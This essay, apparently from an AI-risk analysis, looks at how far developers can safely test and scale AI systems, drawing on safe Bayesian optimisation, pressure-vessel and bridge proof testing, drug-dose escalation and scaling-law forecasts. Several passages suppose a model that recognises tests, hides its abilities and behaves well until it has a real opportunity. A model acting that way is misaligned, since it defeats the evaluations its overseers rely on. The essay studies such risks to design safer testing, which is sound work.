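- The margin never changes by more than L per unit of distance, and the user knows L.
- The user knows an upper limit B on the squared *norm* of the safety function. The norm is a number that is larger for curves that vary more or are more jagged. It depends on the correlation rule that the user chose for the Gaussian process.
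- Measurement errors average zero whatever has happened so far, and never exceed a known size.
- A test has no lasting effect on the system or its surroundings.
- The confidence intervals are wide enough. At round t they must extend √β standard deviations each way, where β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ) and γ is the most information that t tests could give about the function.

The number of rounds depends on how many settings the search can reach and how precise the answer must be. Halving the allowed error, ε, requires at least four times as many rounds.

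Safety alone requires much less, as Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, show. Suppose a reading y has an error of at most E. The true margin at the tested setting is then at least y − E, and at a distance d it is at least

y − E − L × d.

Any setting where this number is zero or more is certainly safe. The Gaussian process is now used only to choose which safe setting to test next, so a poor model wastes tests but does not make them dangerous. This version requires no assumption about the norm, but it still depends completely on L and E.

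### A search that stops short of the threshold

Suppose a developer measures a safety margin of 0.7 at capability level 0, with an error of at most 0.1, and knows that the margin falls by at most 0.5 per unit. The true margin is at least 0.6, so every level up to 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 is safe. The developer then trains a system at level 1.2, measures again, and continues in the same way:

| Level tested | Reading | Smallest possible margin | Next step | Certified up to |
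|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 ± 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 1.7 | 0.15 ± 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 1.9 | 0.09 ± 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1.98 |

The readings fit a true margin that is 0.66 at level 0 and falls by 0.3 per unit, which puts the threshold at 2.2. If later readings match this line, each step is 0.4 times as long as the previous one, and the search never gets past about 2.03. The true margin there is 0.05, the same as the measurement error, so readings are no longer precise enough to confirm that any margin is left. More steps with the same instruments would not shrink the remaining gap of 0.17, but halving the error would reduce it to about 0.08.

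A developer who trains new models in generations would stop earlier. If the smallest step worth taking is 0.3, the search ends at level 1.7, because the next certified step is only 0.2.

An overly cautious value of L slows the search but doesn't reduce how far it can go. If the developer assumed that the margin could fall by 1 per unit, the search would still approach 2.03, but certifying level 2.0 would take 12 readings instead of five.

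Assuming too small a limit is far worse. Suppose the margin starts at 0.7 and falls by 1 per unit, but the developer believes it falls by at most 0.5. The threshold is then at 0.7, and the first certified step, to 1.2, goes well past it even though every reading was accurate and the developer followed the rule exactly.

A developer can partly guard against this mistake by taking less than the full step. A system at level 0.5 would give a reading of about 0.2. Even allowing for both measurement errors, the margin would have fallen by at least 0.35 in half a unit, or 0.7 per unit, which would show that the assumed limit was wrong. Any first step between 0.3 and 0.7 would have exposed the mistake without crossing the threshold. SafeOpt's early tests instead tend to be at the edge of the safe set, because uncertainty is usually greatest there, according to Berkenkamp and colleagues.

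### How the guarantee fails in practice

Fiedler and colleagues measured what happens when users get the assumptions wrong. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a simulated function for which they knew the right answers. With correct confidence intervals, no run tested an unsafe setting. With intervals of two standard deviations, a common rule of thumb, 2,862 runs tested at least one. When they used the correct formula but assumed too small a norm, 1,338 runs did, although the chosen δ allowed only about 100.

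Users turn to rules of thumb because the theoretical intervals are often so wide that the search barely moves. To the authors' knowledge, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used a rule of thumb and so lost the guarantee. Setting a limit on the norm is just as difficult, because engineers cannot work one out from what they normally know about a machine. A very high guess can stop the search, and it is unclear what number would count as very high. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of algorithms that rely on such a limit.

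The version that uses only L and E is easier to justify, because engineers can sometimes get L from physics or a detailed simulation. They can't get it safely by experiment, because they would already need L to know that the experiments were safe.

Researchers have relaxed the assumptions in several ways. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) does without L but still needs a limit on the norm. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting search is safe, but only for functions drawn at random from an assumed family, not in the worst case. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) extend the method to machines with roughly 6 to 20 settings, but they also say that its safety depends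 on valid bounds.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) presents the most flexible version, which replaces both limits with simulation. A computer generates hundreds or thousands of curves that fit the readings so far, and the highest and lowest values at each setting become the bounds. The curves can include sudden jumps if the user builds them into the simulation. Tokmak and colleagues tuned a real pendulum in 20 rounds with no unsafe trial, but their guarantee covers each round separately and allows a 10 per cent chance of failure each time. If each round independently had a 10 per cent chance of an unsafe trial, the chance of at least one in 20 rounds would be 88 per cent. A developer facing irreversible harm would need a much lower chance of failure in each round, or a guarantee for the whole search.

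All these refinements replace one assumption about untested settings with another. Some assumption is needed to infer anything about the next setting from a reading at the current one.

### What an AI developer would have to know

For an AI developer, a setting would include the system's capability and the test's intensity, since raising either can reduce the margin. Suppose the margin falls by at most 0.5 per unit of capability and 0.2 per unit of test intensity. A proven margin of 0.6 then allows 1.2 more units of capability, 3 more units of intensity, or a combination such as 0.4 units of capability and 2 of intensity. A developer who uses most of the margin on scaling has to test the new system gently at first.

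The margin is the hardest thing to supply. A drone's sensors can measure its distance from an obstacle, but evaluators can't measure the distance to a threshold when nobody knows where it is. They could instead measure a precursor, such as the number of steps a model completes in a simulated attack, but the guarantee would then cover the precursor and not the harm.

Errors in AI tests also tend to make the margin look larger than it is. Weak elicitation has this effect, as would a model that recognises tests and hides its abilities. Suppose that every reading in the worked example were too high by 0.2, while the developer still assumed an error of at most 0.05. The rule would keep certifying steps until about level 2.7, half a unit past the threshold. The developer therefore needs an upper limit on how much the tests could have missed, which the spread of repeated scores doesn't provide.

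The starting safe set is easier to find. Models that many people have used for years without severe harm are good candidates, at least under the conditions in which people used them. But conditions change as users connect models to new tools. Berkenkamp and colleagues treat outside conditions, such as the weather around a drone, separately, and their guarantee then requires a known safe setting for every condition that arises. Engineers can sometimes find a starting set by experiment. In *BOATS*, Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues (2024) found one for a gas-turbine burner by trying several settings. AI developers can't do that if one bad trial could cause irreversible harm.

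A value for L is much harder to justify. AI developers have no equivalent of the physics that limits how fast a machine's behaviour changes, and some known changes are steep, such as GPT-4 Turbo's improvement at exploiting software flaws once it had better tools. It is also unclear how to measure the distance between two systems that differ in their training methods as well as the amount of computation. The value would depend on how smoothly capability changes, and researchers who fit scaling laws disagree about that.

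A sudden jump breaks any limit on the rate of change. The developer can allow for one by subtracting the largest plausible jump from every reading, but the search then ends at a much lower level. In the worked example, allowing for a jump of 0.3 moves the end of the search from level 2.03 to 1.03. A developer who can't rule out a jump larger than the current margin can't certify any step.

Safe settings may also lie on the far side of unsafe ones. A much more capable system might be safe if it came with better methods of control, even though the systems in between were not. SafeOpt cannot cross such a gap, because it only spreads outwards from its starting set. Its guarantee covers only the best setting it can safely reach, which may be far worse than the best one overall. Dropping L, as Bottero and colleagues do, does not remove this limit.

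Developers can sometimes close the gap by improving something other than capability. If better containment raised the margin by 0.3 at every level in the worked example, the search could continue to about level 3.03, one unit further. A practical advantage of the cautious approach is that it gives developers who want to scale up a direct reason to pay for better containment and more accurate tests, because both extend the certified range.

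The numbers needed to make the guarantee valid for AI do not exist yet, so a developer who used this method to claim a 99 per cent probability of safety would be guessing. The method is more useful as a way to make developers commit to a prediction and a stopping point in advance. If they write down their values for L and E before each step, the next reading can show that the prediction was wrong, and the values they chose determine when to stop. This works only if the steps are short enough for a bad reading to arrive before the harm.

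### Why an agent that tries everything meets disaster

SafeOpt is safe partly because it doesn't try to find the best setting overall. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows the danger of insisting on finding it. The paper's theorem concerns an agent that learns by acting and receiving rewards. Such an agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if its expected future reward is certain to approach the best still available to it, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

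Cohen and colleagues prove that, for such an agent, every event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity with even a small fixed chance of bringing it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is certain to end up either destroyed or incapacitated, their term for being so limited that it could no longer destroy itself.

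The agent can never rule out that some other course of action would earn more reward than its current one, so to be certain of becoming optimal it must keep trying everything. If one course has even a small fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, enough attempts will almost certainly destroy it. The theorem assumes that no course of action gives nearly the maximum reward forever, because an agent that had found one could stop exploring. A destroyed agent still counts as optimal, since nothing it could do from then on would be better.

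Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can reach any state from any other, and so can recover from every mistake. A developer near a dangerous threshold cannot assume that. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) makes the related point that where there may be many traps, no agent can guarantee a limit on how much worse it will do than if it had followed the best possible course.

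The theorem rules out a policy of exploring until nothing better could possibly remain. A developer has to accept that some safe, more capable systems may never be built because nobody can show beforehand that they are safe. But the theorem does not show that all exploration ends in disaster. No real agent could meet its standard, since no computable agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and no developer needs to perform well in every conceivable world.

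Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. It eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops a pessimistic agent that hands control to safe mentors both at random times and whenever it loses confidence that it can earn rewards near the top of the range. It avoids the irrecoverable states that its mentors avoid. Relying on mentors is useful where people already know the dangers, but a developer near the threshold has no mentor who has been beyond it.

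### When a set rate of harm is acceptable

Doctors who test new cancer drugs also advance in steps, but they accept that some steps will go too far. They look for the highest tolerable dose, which they may define as the dose at which a third of patients have serious side effects. Too much caution is also a problem, because a lower dose may do the patient little good.

Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998) designed a method called escalation with overdose control. Before treating each patient, doctors use all earlier results to update their estimate of the highest tolerable dose. They then give the dose that has a chosen probability of being too high, often 25 per cent. At 25 per cent, if the highest tolerable dose is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 300 milligrams, the next patient receives 150.

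The 25 per cent rule is the best choice if each milligram above the highest tolerable dose is three times as bad as each milligram below it. But the rule limits the risk for each patient, not for the whole trial. If the doctors raise the dose three times, each time with a 25 per cent chance of exceeding the highest tolerable dose, they will more likely than not give at least one overdose.

They can accept this because each overdose harms one patient, who agreed to the risk and can often be treated, and because the result makes the next dose safer. Neither reason applies to a harm that is irreversible and affects everyone. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to go ahead, the acceptable probability of danger was about 1 per cent, not 25. AI developers could reasonably use overdose control for limited harms, such as damage to a practice network that they can rebuild. They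 would need certified steps for harms that would leave nobody able to adjust the next test.

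## The case for testing to a fixed margin and never to failure

A developer who advances in certified steps may still gradually approach the limit of what is safe, and doctors looking for the highest tolerable dose approach it deliberately. An engineer who approves a bridge needs to know only that it will carry the expected traffic with something to spare, not what load would bring it down. On this view, an AI developer who wants to release a system for a particular use should show that it is safe somewhat beyond that use and then stop testing, even if nobody knows how far away the threshold is.

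In a destructive test, engineers load a spare specimen until it breaks, to learn how much load it can bear. In a proof test, they load the article that people will use to a set margin above its working load, and stop. *Pressure Testing* (Lower, 2024), a talk by an engineer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes both for pressure equipment. Manufacturers can burst a specimen to find its maximum working pressure when they can't calculate it from design rules, though they do this less often now that they have computer models of stress. The ordinary pressure test is meant only to find leaks and gross structural defects.

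### How a proof test removes weak parts

Suppose the strengths of a batch of parts are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and each part must carry a load of 80. That load is 1.33 standard deviations below the mean, so 9.1 per cent of the parts are too weak. If the manufacturer applies a proof load of 80 to every part, exactly those parts break, and the rest are strong enough.

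In general, let F(s) be the share of parts weaker than s before the test, and let q be the proof load. Among the parts that pass, the share weaker than s is

[F(s) − F(q)] / [1 − F(q)]

when s is above q, and zero when s is below it. The test doesn't make any part stronger. It cuts off the lower end of the distribution by breaking the weak parts early:

| Proof load | Break in the test | Break in use | Loss per 100 parts if every break costs 1 | Loss if a break in use costs 10 |
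|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.1% | 9.1 | 91 |
| 70 | 2.3% | 6.8% | 9.1 | 71 |
| 80 | 9.1% | 0 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 90 | 25% | 0 | 25 | 25 |

Proof testing is worthwhile only because a part that breaks on a test stand, with people standing clear, usually does much less damage than one that breaks in use. If a break did the same damage in both places, testing at any load would be no better than not testing, and a load above 80 would be worse because it would break parts that would have lasted in use.

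Engineers add a margin because they don't know the working load exactly. Let c be the cost of a break in the test and C the cost of a break in use. A part that can just bear a load r will break in use if the load ever exceeds r. Breaking it in the test is worthwhile when c is less than C times the chance of that happening, so the best proof load q satisfies

P(highest load in use > q) = c/C.

Suppose the highest load a part faces in use has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 8. If a part that breaks in use costs 10 times as much as one that breaks in the test, the best proof load is about 90. If it costs 100 times as much, the best proof load is about 99. If the costs are equal, the best proof load is one that use is certain to exceed, so the test gains nothing. The rule assumes that testing is free and doesn't harm strong parts, and that the manufacturer puts every survivor into use.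 At a proof load of 99, nearly half of these parts would break, so a manufacturer who needed that margin would want a stronger design.

This is a serious problem for proof-testing an AI system for a severe, irreversible harm. If an accident in the laboratory would be as bad as one outside it, c/C is 1, and a test that can only end in harm or no harm is not worth running. A proof test becomes worthwhile if evaluators can contain the failure, or if they can detect that it is approaching and stop.

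### Margins for pressure vessels

Pressure-vessel codes set the margin as a multiple of the highest pressure allowed in service. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/68/EU* (2014) requires a water test at the greater of 1.43 times that pressure and 1.25 times the maximum load in service, adjusted for temperature. The US Coast Guard's rules require at least 1.30 times the maximum working pressure (reprinted by CustomsMobile, version checked in February 2026).

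The Coast Guard's minimum factor, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, falls to 1.10 when inspectors test with gas instead of water. The rules allow gas only for vessels that can't safely hold water, or that can't be dried and must contain no trace of it. Engineers Edge, a reference site, gives the same two factors for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers code, adjusted for test temperature.

When a vessel fails, compressed gas releases its own stored energy in addition to the energy in the stretched walls, so a failed gas test is more dangerous. The smaller margin therefore fits the rule above, that a lower proof load is justified when a failure during the test would do more harm, although it gives the inspectors a weaker guarantee.

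These margins work partly because protective devices limit the pressure in service. The European directive requires such devices where the pressure could foreseeably exceed the maximum, and they must keep any momentary surge to no more than 10 per cent above it. A vessel that has passed a test at 1.43 times the maximum should then never be exposed to more than 1.1 times the maximum in service. The directive also requires steel that gives way gradually, which normally means that it must stretch by at least 14 per cent in a standard test before it breaks.

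According to the directive's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, manufacturers may use another test where the water test would be harmful or impractical. Before they run that other test, they must take additional measures, such as examining the vessel by non-destructive methods.

### Choosing the load for an old bridge

No single factor suits every old bridge, because bridges deteriorate differently and the original drawings may be missing. A small test load proves little, and a large one may damage the bridge. In *Proof load testing for bridge assessment and upgrading*, Faber, Val and Stewart (2000) calculate the proof load needed to reach a target level of reliability, accounting for deterioration and the risk of the test itself.

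Kapoor, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *A decision theoretic approach towards planning of proof load tests*, instead look for the load with the lowest expected cost. They use a computer model of a bridge designed to last 100 years and simulate a test in year 85. They consider loads between 0.5 and 2 times the characteristic live load, a standard high value for the heaviest traffic in a year. The test costs 0.1 per cent of the price of the bridge, and a collapse costs the full price. The expected cost falls until the load reaches 1.2 times the characteristic value, then rises because the risk of breaking the bridge grows faster than the benefit of the test.

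It is puzzling that testing has any benefit in this model, because a collapse costs the same in the test as in service. In practice, a road authority can save a bridge by acting on a warning, but in the model nobody repairs or closes a bridge that responds badly, so any bridge that would have fallen under traffic still falls, either in the test or afterwards. The benefit seems to come from adding up the probability of failure in each remaining year, which counts a very weak bridge many times in service but only once in the test. The figure of 1.2 is therefore poor evidence for how hard to test anything else, although comparing loads by their expected cost is sensible.

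Engineers look for warnings in the strain on the concrete and steel, in new or widening cracks, and in how far the bridge bends. Kapoor and colleagues note that German and American guidelines set limits for these signs in buildings but not in bridges, and that researchers have more recently proposed limits for bridges. In the second part of the model, engineers measure how the bridge responds and apply a higher load only if the response is below a limit chosen beforehand. With the more precise of two monitoring systems, which was worth its higher price, the best limit was a response 58 per cent above the average prediction. About 99 per cent of bridges would stay below that limit, so the rule would rarely stop a test.

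Whether a structure gives warning in time to stop the test depends on how it fails. Lantsoght's *Methodology for proof load testing* restricts a quick form of the test to bridges that engineers understand well and that fail in a ductile way, bending visibly before they break. A brittle structure can look normal until it breaks, so by the time a sign appears, it may be too late to remove the load.

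A test is more informative, and more dangerous, when less is known beforehand. Kapoor and colleagues assumed they had a good statistical description of the bridge's strength, and they expect the best test load to be higher when engineers lack one. *Decision theoretic approach for identification of optimal proof* (2021) studies that case for an 8-metre, single-lane bridge and vehicles of more than 80 tonnes. It finds a load that is worth its risk and meets the reliability target, but the calculation still needs some basic knowledge of the bridge. A near-threshold AI system is more like this bridge than like one whose strength engineers can describe in advance.

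### When the test weakens what passes

Glass and ceramics are brittle, so engineers who use them can't wait for visible bending. These materials break from tiny cracks, which grow slowly under load, especially when water is present. Evans and Wiederhorn (1973), in *Proof Testing of Ceramic Materials*, worked out how long a part must last after passing a proof test. They describe the speed of a crack as

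v = AKⁿ,

where K measures the intensity of the stress at the tip of the crack, and A and n depend on the material and its surroundings. A crack grows until K reaches a critical value, and then the part breaks.

A part that survives a proof stress σₚ can't contain a crack big enough to break it at that stress. At the lower working stress σₐ, the crack therefore has some way to grow before it becomes critical. The shortest time this can take is proportional to

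(σₚ/σₐ)ⁿ⁻² / σₐ².

For glass in water, n is about 15, so doubling the proof stress multiplies the guaranteed life by about 8,000 at the same working stress. Evans and Wiederhorn applied a proof stress 1.35 times the working stress to glass specimens, then tested 50 at each of two stress levels. All 100 lasted longer than their calculated minimum.

This guarantee is safe only if the cracks hardly grow during the test itself. Tighe and Wiederhorn (1981), in *Application of Proof Testing to Brittle Materials at High Temperatures*, reprint an experiment in which Ritter and colleagues checked this with glass microscope slides. They scratched the slides in the same way, loaded them in groups of 50 to a stress that broke about 40 per cent, and measured the strength of the survivors. The results depended on the surroundings and on how quickly the researchers removed the load:

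| Surroundings | Fast unloading (132 MPa per second) | Slower unloading (5.3 MPa per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid nitrogen | Stronger than untested slides | Stronger |
| Dry nitrogen gas | Stronger | No clear change |
| Air | Stronger | Weaker than untested slides |
| Water | No clear change | Stronger (an unexplained exception) |

In air, with slower unloading, the test broke a large share of the slides and left a group of survivors weaker than untested slides. Ritter and colleagues add that even a poorly controlled test would have removed parts with gross manufacturing flaws. Their slides had no such flaws, because they had all received the same scratches.

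Fuller, Wiederhorn and colleagues (1979), in *Proof Testing of Ceramics*, explain how survivors can be so weak. Cracks keep growing while the load comes off, and the test may end just before a part would have broken. By their theory, the lowest possible strength among the survivors depends on the material, its surroundings and the speed of unloading, but not on the proof load. In one calculation for moist air, with the typical strength set at 100, a part could pass a proof stress of 65 and be left with a strength as low as 3.5. Unloading 1,000 times faster raised that minimum to 35. Parts this weak would be very rare, but an engineer could no longer assume that a part that passed at 65 could bear 65 again.

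Metal equipment can also fail at a lower pressure when inspectors test it again after a failure and repair. Most of the reported drops were below 10 per cent, according to Lower, though one was 62 per cent. Pressure tests miss small manufacturing defects, fatigue and poor toughness, and other methods are often better for checking whether equipment is still fit for use.

### Where AI differs from steel and glass

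To apply proof testing to AI, a developer could treat test intensity as the load and harmful behaviour as the failure. A system's strength would then be the greatest intensity it can undergo without causing harm. But a factor such as 1.43 has to multiply a known working load, and an AI system has none. Users may try more often than the evaluators did, or build better tools. A test that allows 2.5 million tokens per task is less intense than ordinary use if a customer can use 50 million. Evaluators may therefore apply less than the working load while believing they are applying a proof load.

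AI systems also have no single scale of strength. A bridge that holds 90 tonnes will normally hold 80 tonnes in the same position, so one test covers all lighter loads. But an AI system that stays harmless through a long cybersecurity test may still help someone with a dangerous biology project, or respond badly to a short request that no evaluator thought of.

In the strength example, suppose that strength in the test and strength in use have the same distribution as before, but a correlation of 0.8 instead of being identical. A proof load of 80 still breaks 9.1 per cent of the parts, but the survivors now have a 4.5 per cent chance of failing in use, instead of none. The test and use together break about 13 per cent of the parts, compared with 9.1 per cent if nobody had tested. A proof load of 90 lowers the survivors' risk to 1.5 per cent, and a load of 100 lowers it to 0.3 per cent but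 breaks half the parts. A bigger margin can make up for an unrealistic test only if failures during testing do little harm.

A developer can make an exact copy of a model to test to failure, which an engineer cannot do with a bridge. But when a steel specimen breaks in a well-designed test, the damage stays in the test area, while a copy of a dangerous model fails by doing the dangerous thing, which may harm people outside the laboratory. Smaller models are safer to test this way, but they are useful substitutes only if their behaviour predicts what the larger model will do.

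One advantage of testing AI is that running a model doesn't change its weights, the numbers set by training, so evaluators can return to the original version however hard they have tested it. Further training to bring out an ability does change a copy's weights, though, and returning to the original version doesn't undo changes that an agent has made to outside systems. Evaluators therefore have to end a test as carefully as they begin it, by restoring safeguards, closing any internet access, and securing or deleting the altered copies.

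It is less clear whether AI systems fail in a ductile or brittle way. Evaluators get a warning, as they would from a bending beam, if a model completes more and more steps of a simulated attack, but they get none if it recognises the test and behaves well until it has a real opportunity. Pressure-vessel rules keep brittle steel out of ordinary use, but AI developers have no comparable test to show that a system will give warning before it causes harm.

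### Setting the margin and the stopping signs in advance

An AI developer can still copy the procedure, even if the numbers don't carry over. The developer would first state the permitted use, including how much computation a task may use and which tools the system may access, and then enforce those limits as a relief valve limits pressure. If a service stopped every task at 10 million tokens, evaluators could test it at 14.3 million, using the European factor of 1.43. That factor comes from experience with pressure equipment, not AI, so the developer would need to justify the choice of factor for each kind of harm.

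If users can get round the limit by splitting a large task into many small ones, the test has to cover that too. If the developer publishes the weights and anyone can run or retrain the model without limits, there is no maximum working load, so no proof test can certify the system for everything people may do with it.

As with certified steps, the evaluators would commit to their predictions and stopping limits before testing. They would increase the intensity only while the results stayed within those limits, and would stop at the chosen margin even if all had gone well. A team that decides as it goes can find a reason to run one more trial after a clean result, or explain away a warning when a release date is near. Some developers already publish capability levels at which they promise to act, but a proof test also needs a limit on how intense the testing will get.

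A pass should also expire, as it does for glass that cracks slowly under load. If better tools and more computation increased the load users could apply by 5 per cent a month, a factor of 1.43 would last about seven months. The developer could repeat the test before then or tighten the limits on use.

Advocates of testing hard can fairly object that a pass shows little about how much margin remains beyond the level tested. A part that has survived a load of 90 may fail at 91 or at 150. The remaining margin matters much more to a developer who wants to train a more capable system, which would have to pass its own test, than to one who only wants to offer the present system for a limited use.

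Sometimes even the fixed margin requires a test that is too dangerous to run. Evans and Wiederhorn consider the same problem in glass, and advise engineers to use another material if the proof stress needed for the required lifetime would break too many parts. An AI developer in that position could narrow the permitted use until an acceptable test covered it, or keep the system out of use.

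## The case for predicting the threshold from smaller models

Some AI researchers hope to predict what a large model will be able to do from much smaller, plainly harmless ones. Developers would then not have to build a dangerous system to find out that it is dangerous. Manufacturers of pressure vessels have already made a similar change, and burst fewer vessels in tests now that they can calculate stress on a computer.

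A forecast carries almost no hazard. In the running example, a test that detects 95 per cent of dangerous systems is worth 3.1 minus about 1 for each percentage point of test hazard, while an equally accurate forecast is worth the full 3.1. A forecast is also made before training, so it can prevent harm that a powerful system might do inside the company before anyone tests it. It could even provide the limit on the rate of change that a developer needs before taking certified steps.

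Training a small model also takes little compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that one training run for a model with 1 billion parameters (weights) takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million parameters, or 65,536 at 4 million.

How reliable a forecast is depends on what it predicts. Researchers can forecast fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text, and they can sometimes forecast which tasks it will be able to do. They have hardly begun to forecast how it will be inclined to behave.

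### Predicting loss

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Researchers score its predictions by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). This average is called the *pretraining loss*, or log-perplexity. For example, if a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, its loss would be (0.69 + 0.22 + 1.61)/3 = 0.84. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

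The most widely used scaling law for loss is the curve

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain however large both became. Researchers choose E, A, B, a and b to fit a series of small models. The computation C needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. If the developer divides it between size and data in the best way, the avoidable part of the loss (everything above E) is proportional to 1/Cᵍ, where g = ab/(a + b). With a and b both at 0.31, g is 0.155, and every tenfold increase in computation removes 30 per cent of the avoidable loss.

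Getting a good curve from small models takes more work than most researchers put in. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. The results depended mainly on how thoroughly they tuned the training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. They could see no law when they tried only four combinations of settings per size. The law was visible but imprecise with 64 combinations, and accurate only with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of combinations came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

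Even a well-fitted law becomes unreliable a long way from the data. Lourie and colleagues could extrapolate across about one order of magnitude. Beyond that, small sampling errors grew, and independent estimates of E varied wildly. An invented example shows how much this matters. Both of these laws fit three measurements almost equally well:

| Computation (operations) | Law with E = 0.5 | Law with E = 0.6 |
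|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ (measured) | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10²¹ (measured) | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 10²² (measured) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10²⁵ (forecast) | 0.67 | 0.72 |

If danger begins at a loss of 0.65, the threshold is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations under the first law and about 1.3 × 10²⁷ under the second, more than 60 times as much. A developer who had measured only the three small models would have no good way to choose between the two laws.

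### Why a score of zero says so little

Harm depends on which tasks a model can do, so the developer has to use loss to predict task performance. The usual forecast uses one curve to predict loss from computation and a second to predict accuracy on a task from loss. The second curve is normally S-shaped, with accuracy that is near zero for weak models, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near the top.

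The trouble is that small models often get every question wrong. Let c be the logarithm of the training computation to base 10, and suppose accuracy follows

accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(−2(c − m)))

where m is the value of c at which the model gets half the questions right. If m is 23, a model trained with 10²⁰ operations gets 0.25 per cent right. If m is 25, it gets 0.005 per cent. On a test of 100 questions, the most likely score is zero in both cases. But at 10²⁴ operations, the model gets 88 per cent right in the first case and 12 per cent in the second.

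Errors of this size happen with real models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted a standard curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would answer nearly every question correctly, but it answered 12 per cent correctly.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

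In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to abilities that larger models had and small ones lacked, which became known as *emergent* abilities. If dangerous abilities emerged in this way, testing small models would give no warning of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes two objections. Some smaller models did well on supposedly emergent tasks, and some of the jumps in performance might have come from the way researchers scored the tasks.

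The second objection is easy to see with arithmetic. Imagine a task of 32 steps, the length of AISI's simulated attack *The Last Ones*, in which a model must get every step right and has the same independent chance at each. As that chance improves, success on the whole task rises like this:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
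| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

The number of completed steps would rise steadily, while the number of completed attacks would jump. This helps forecasting, because a smooth measure may exist even when the score that matters appears to jump. But the jump isn't harmless, because an attacker who needs all 32 steps gains a great deal when the model's success rate on each step rises from 95 to 99 per cent.

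Lourie and colleagues conclude from later work, though, that carefully chosen measures remove only some of the irregularity. Du and colleagues proposed plotting abilities against pretraining loss instead of size or computation. This deals with the first objection, since a small model trained on enough data can have the same loss as a larger one. Their approach still requires a model that has reached the relevant loss, or a reliable way to extend the curve to it.

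### Giving small models some help

Researchers have tried several ways to get information from a model that would otherwise score zero. Some replace accuracy with the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Others let the model try each problem until it succeeds, which can take an enormous number of attempts. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a family of models on varying amounts of material from the task, which made the ability appear in smaller models. They then fitted a law relating the amount of material to the point at which the ability appears, and used it to forecast that point for models without such training.

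van Adrichem and colleagues give the model part of the solution instead. They call their test's difficulty setting the *hint level*, H, where zero means no help. One method shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. A third lets a stronger model influence each token that the weaker one writes. Accuracy then depends on both computation and help:

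accuracy = the greater of F and L + (A − L) × σ(β₁c + β₂H + β₃)

Here σ is the S-shaped function used above, F is a floor for lucky guesses, and L and A set the bottom and top of the curve. The important numbers are β₁ and β₂, because their ratio converts help into an equivalent amount of computation. If β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 6, showing a model half the solution has the same effect as multiplying its training computation by 10¹·⁵, or about 32. So if a small model gets a third of the problems right with half the solution, a model trained with 32 times the computation should get a third right with no help.

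The most careful trial used Delphi, an openly available series of models trained to one recipe with 12 different amounts of computation. On school mathematics problems, Delphi models trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored barely above zero. When shown half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7 per cent. Using models of up to 10²⁰ operations and the help of a stronger model, van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score of 25.9 per cent, while one from a standard scaling law was 13 points too low.

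Forecasts made with hints had a median error of 4.3 points across several families of models and three mathematics and expert-knowledge tests, compared with 21 for a standard law. Hints reduced the error in the failed Qwen2.5 forecast from 88 points to 3. They gave the better forecast for the largest model in 17 of 19 comparisons.

These are the best results so far for predicting performance on tasks that small models fail, but they come with conditions. The researchers left out cases in which every model scored zero without hints, where a forecast of zero would have been trivially right. A safety team can't leave those cases out, because it doesn't know whether the next model will score zero. On Delphi, the researchers also had to average over several training runs at most sizes. With only one run at each size, the mean error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

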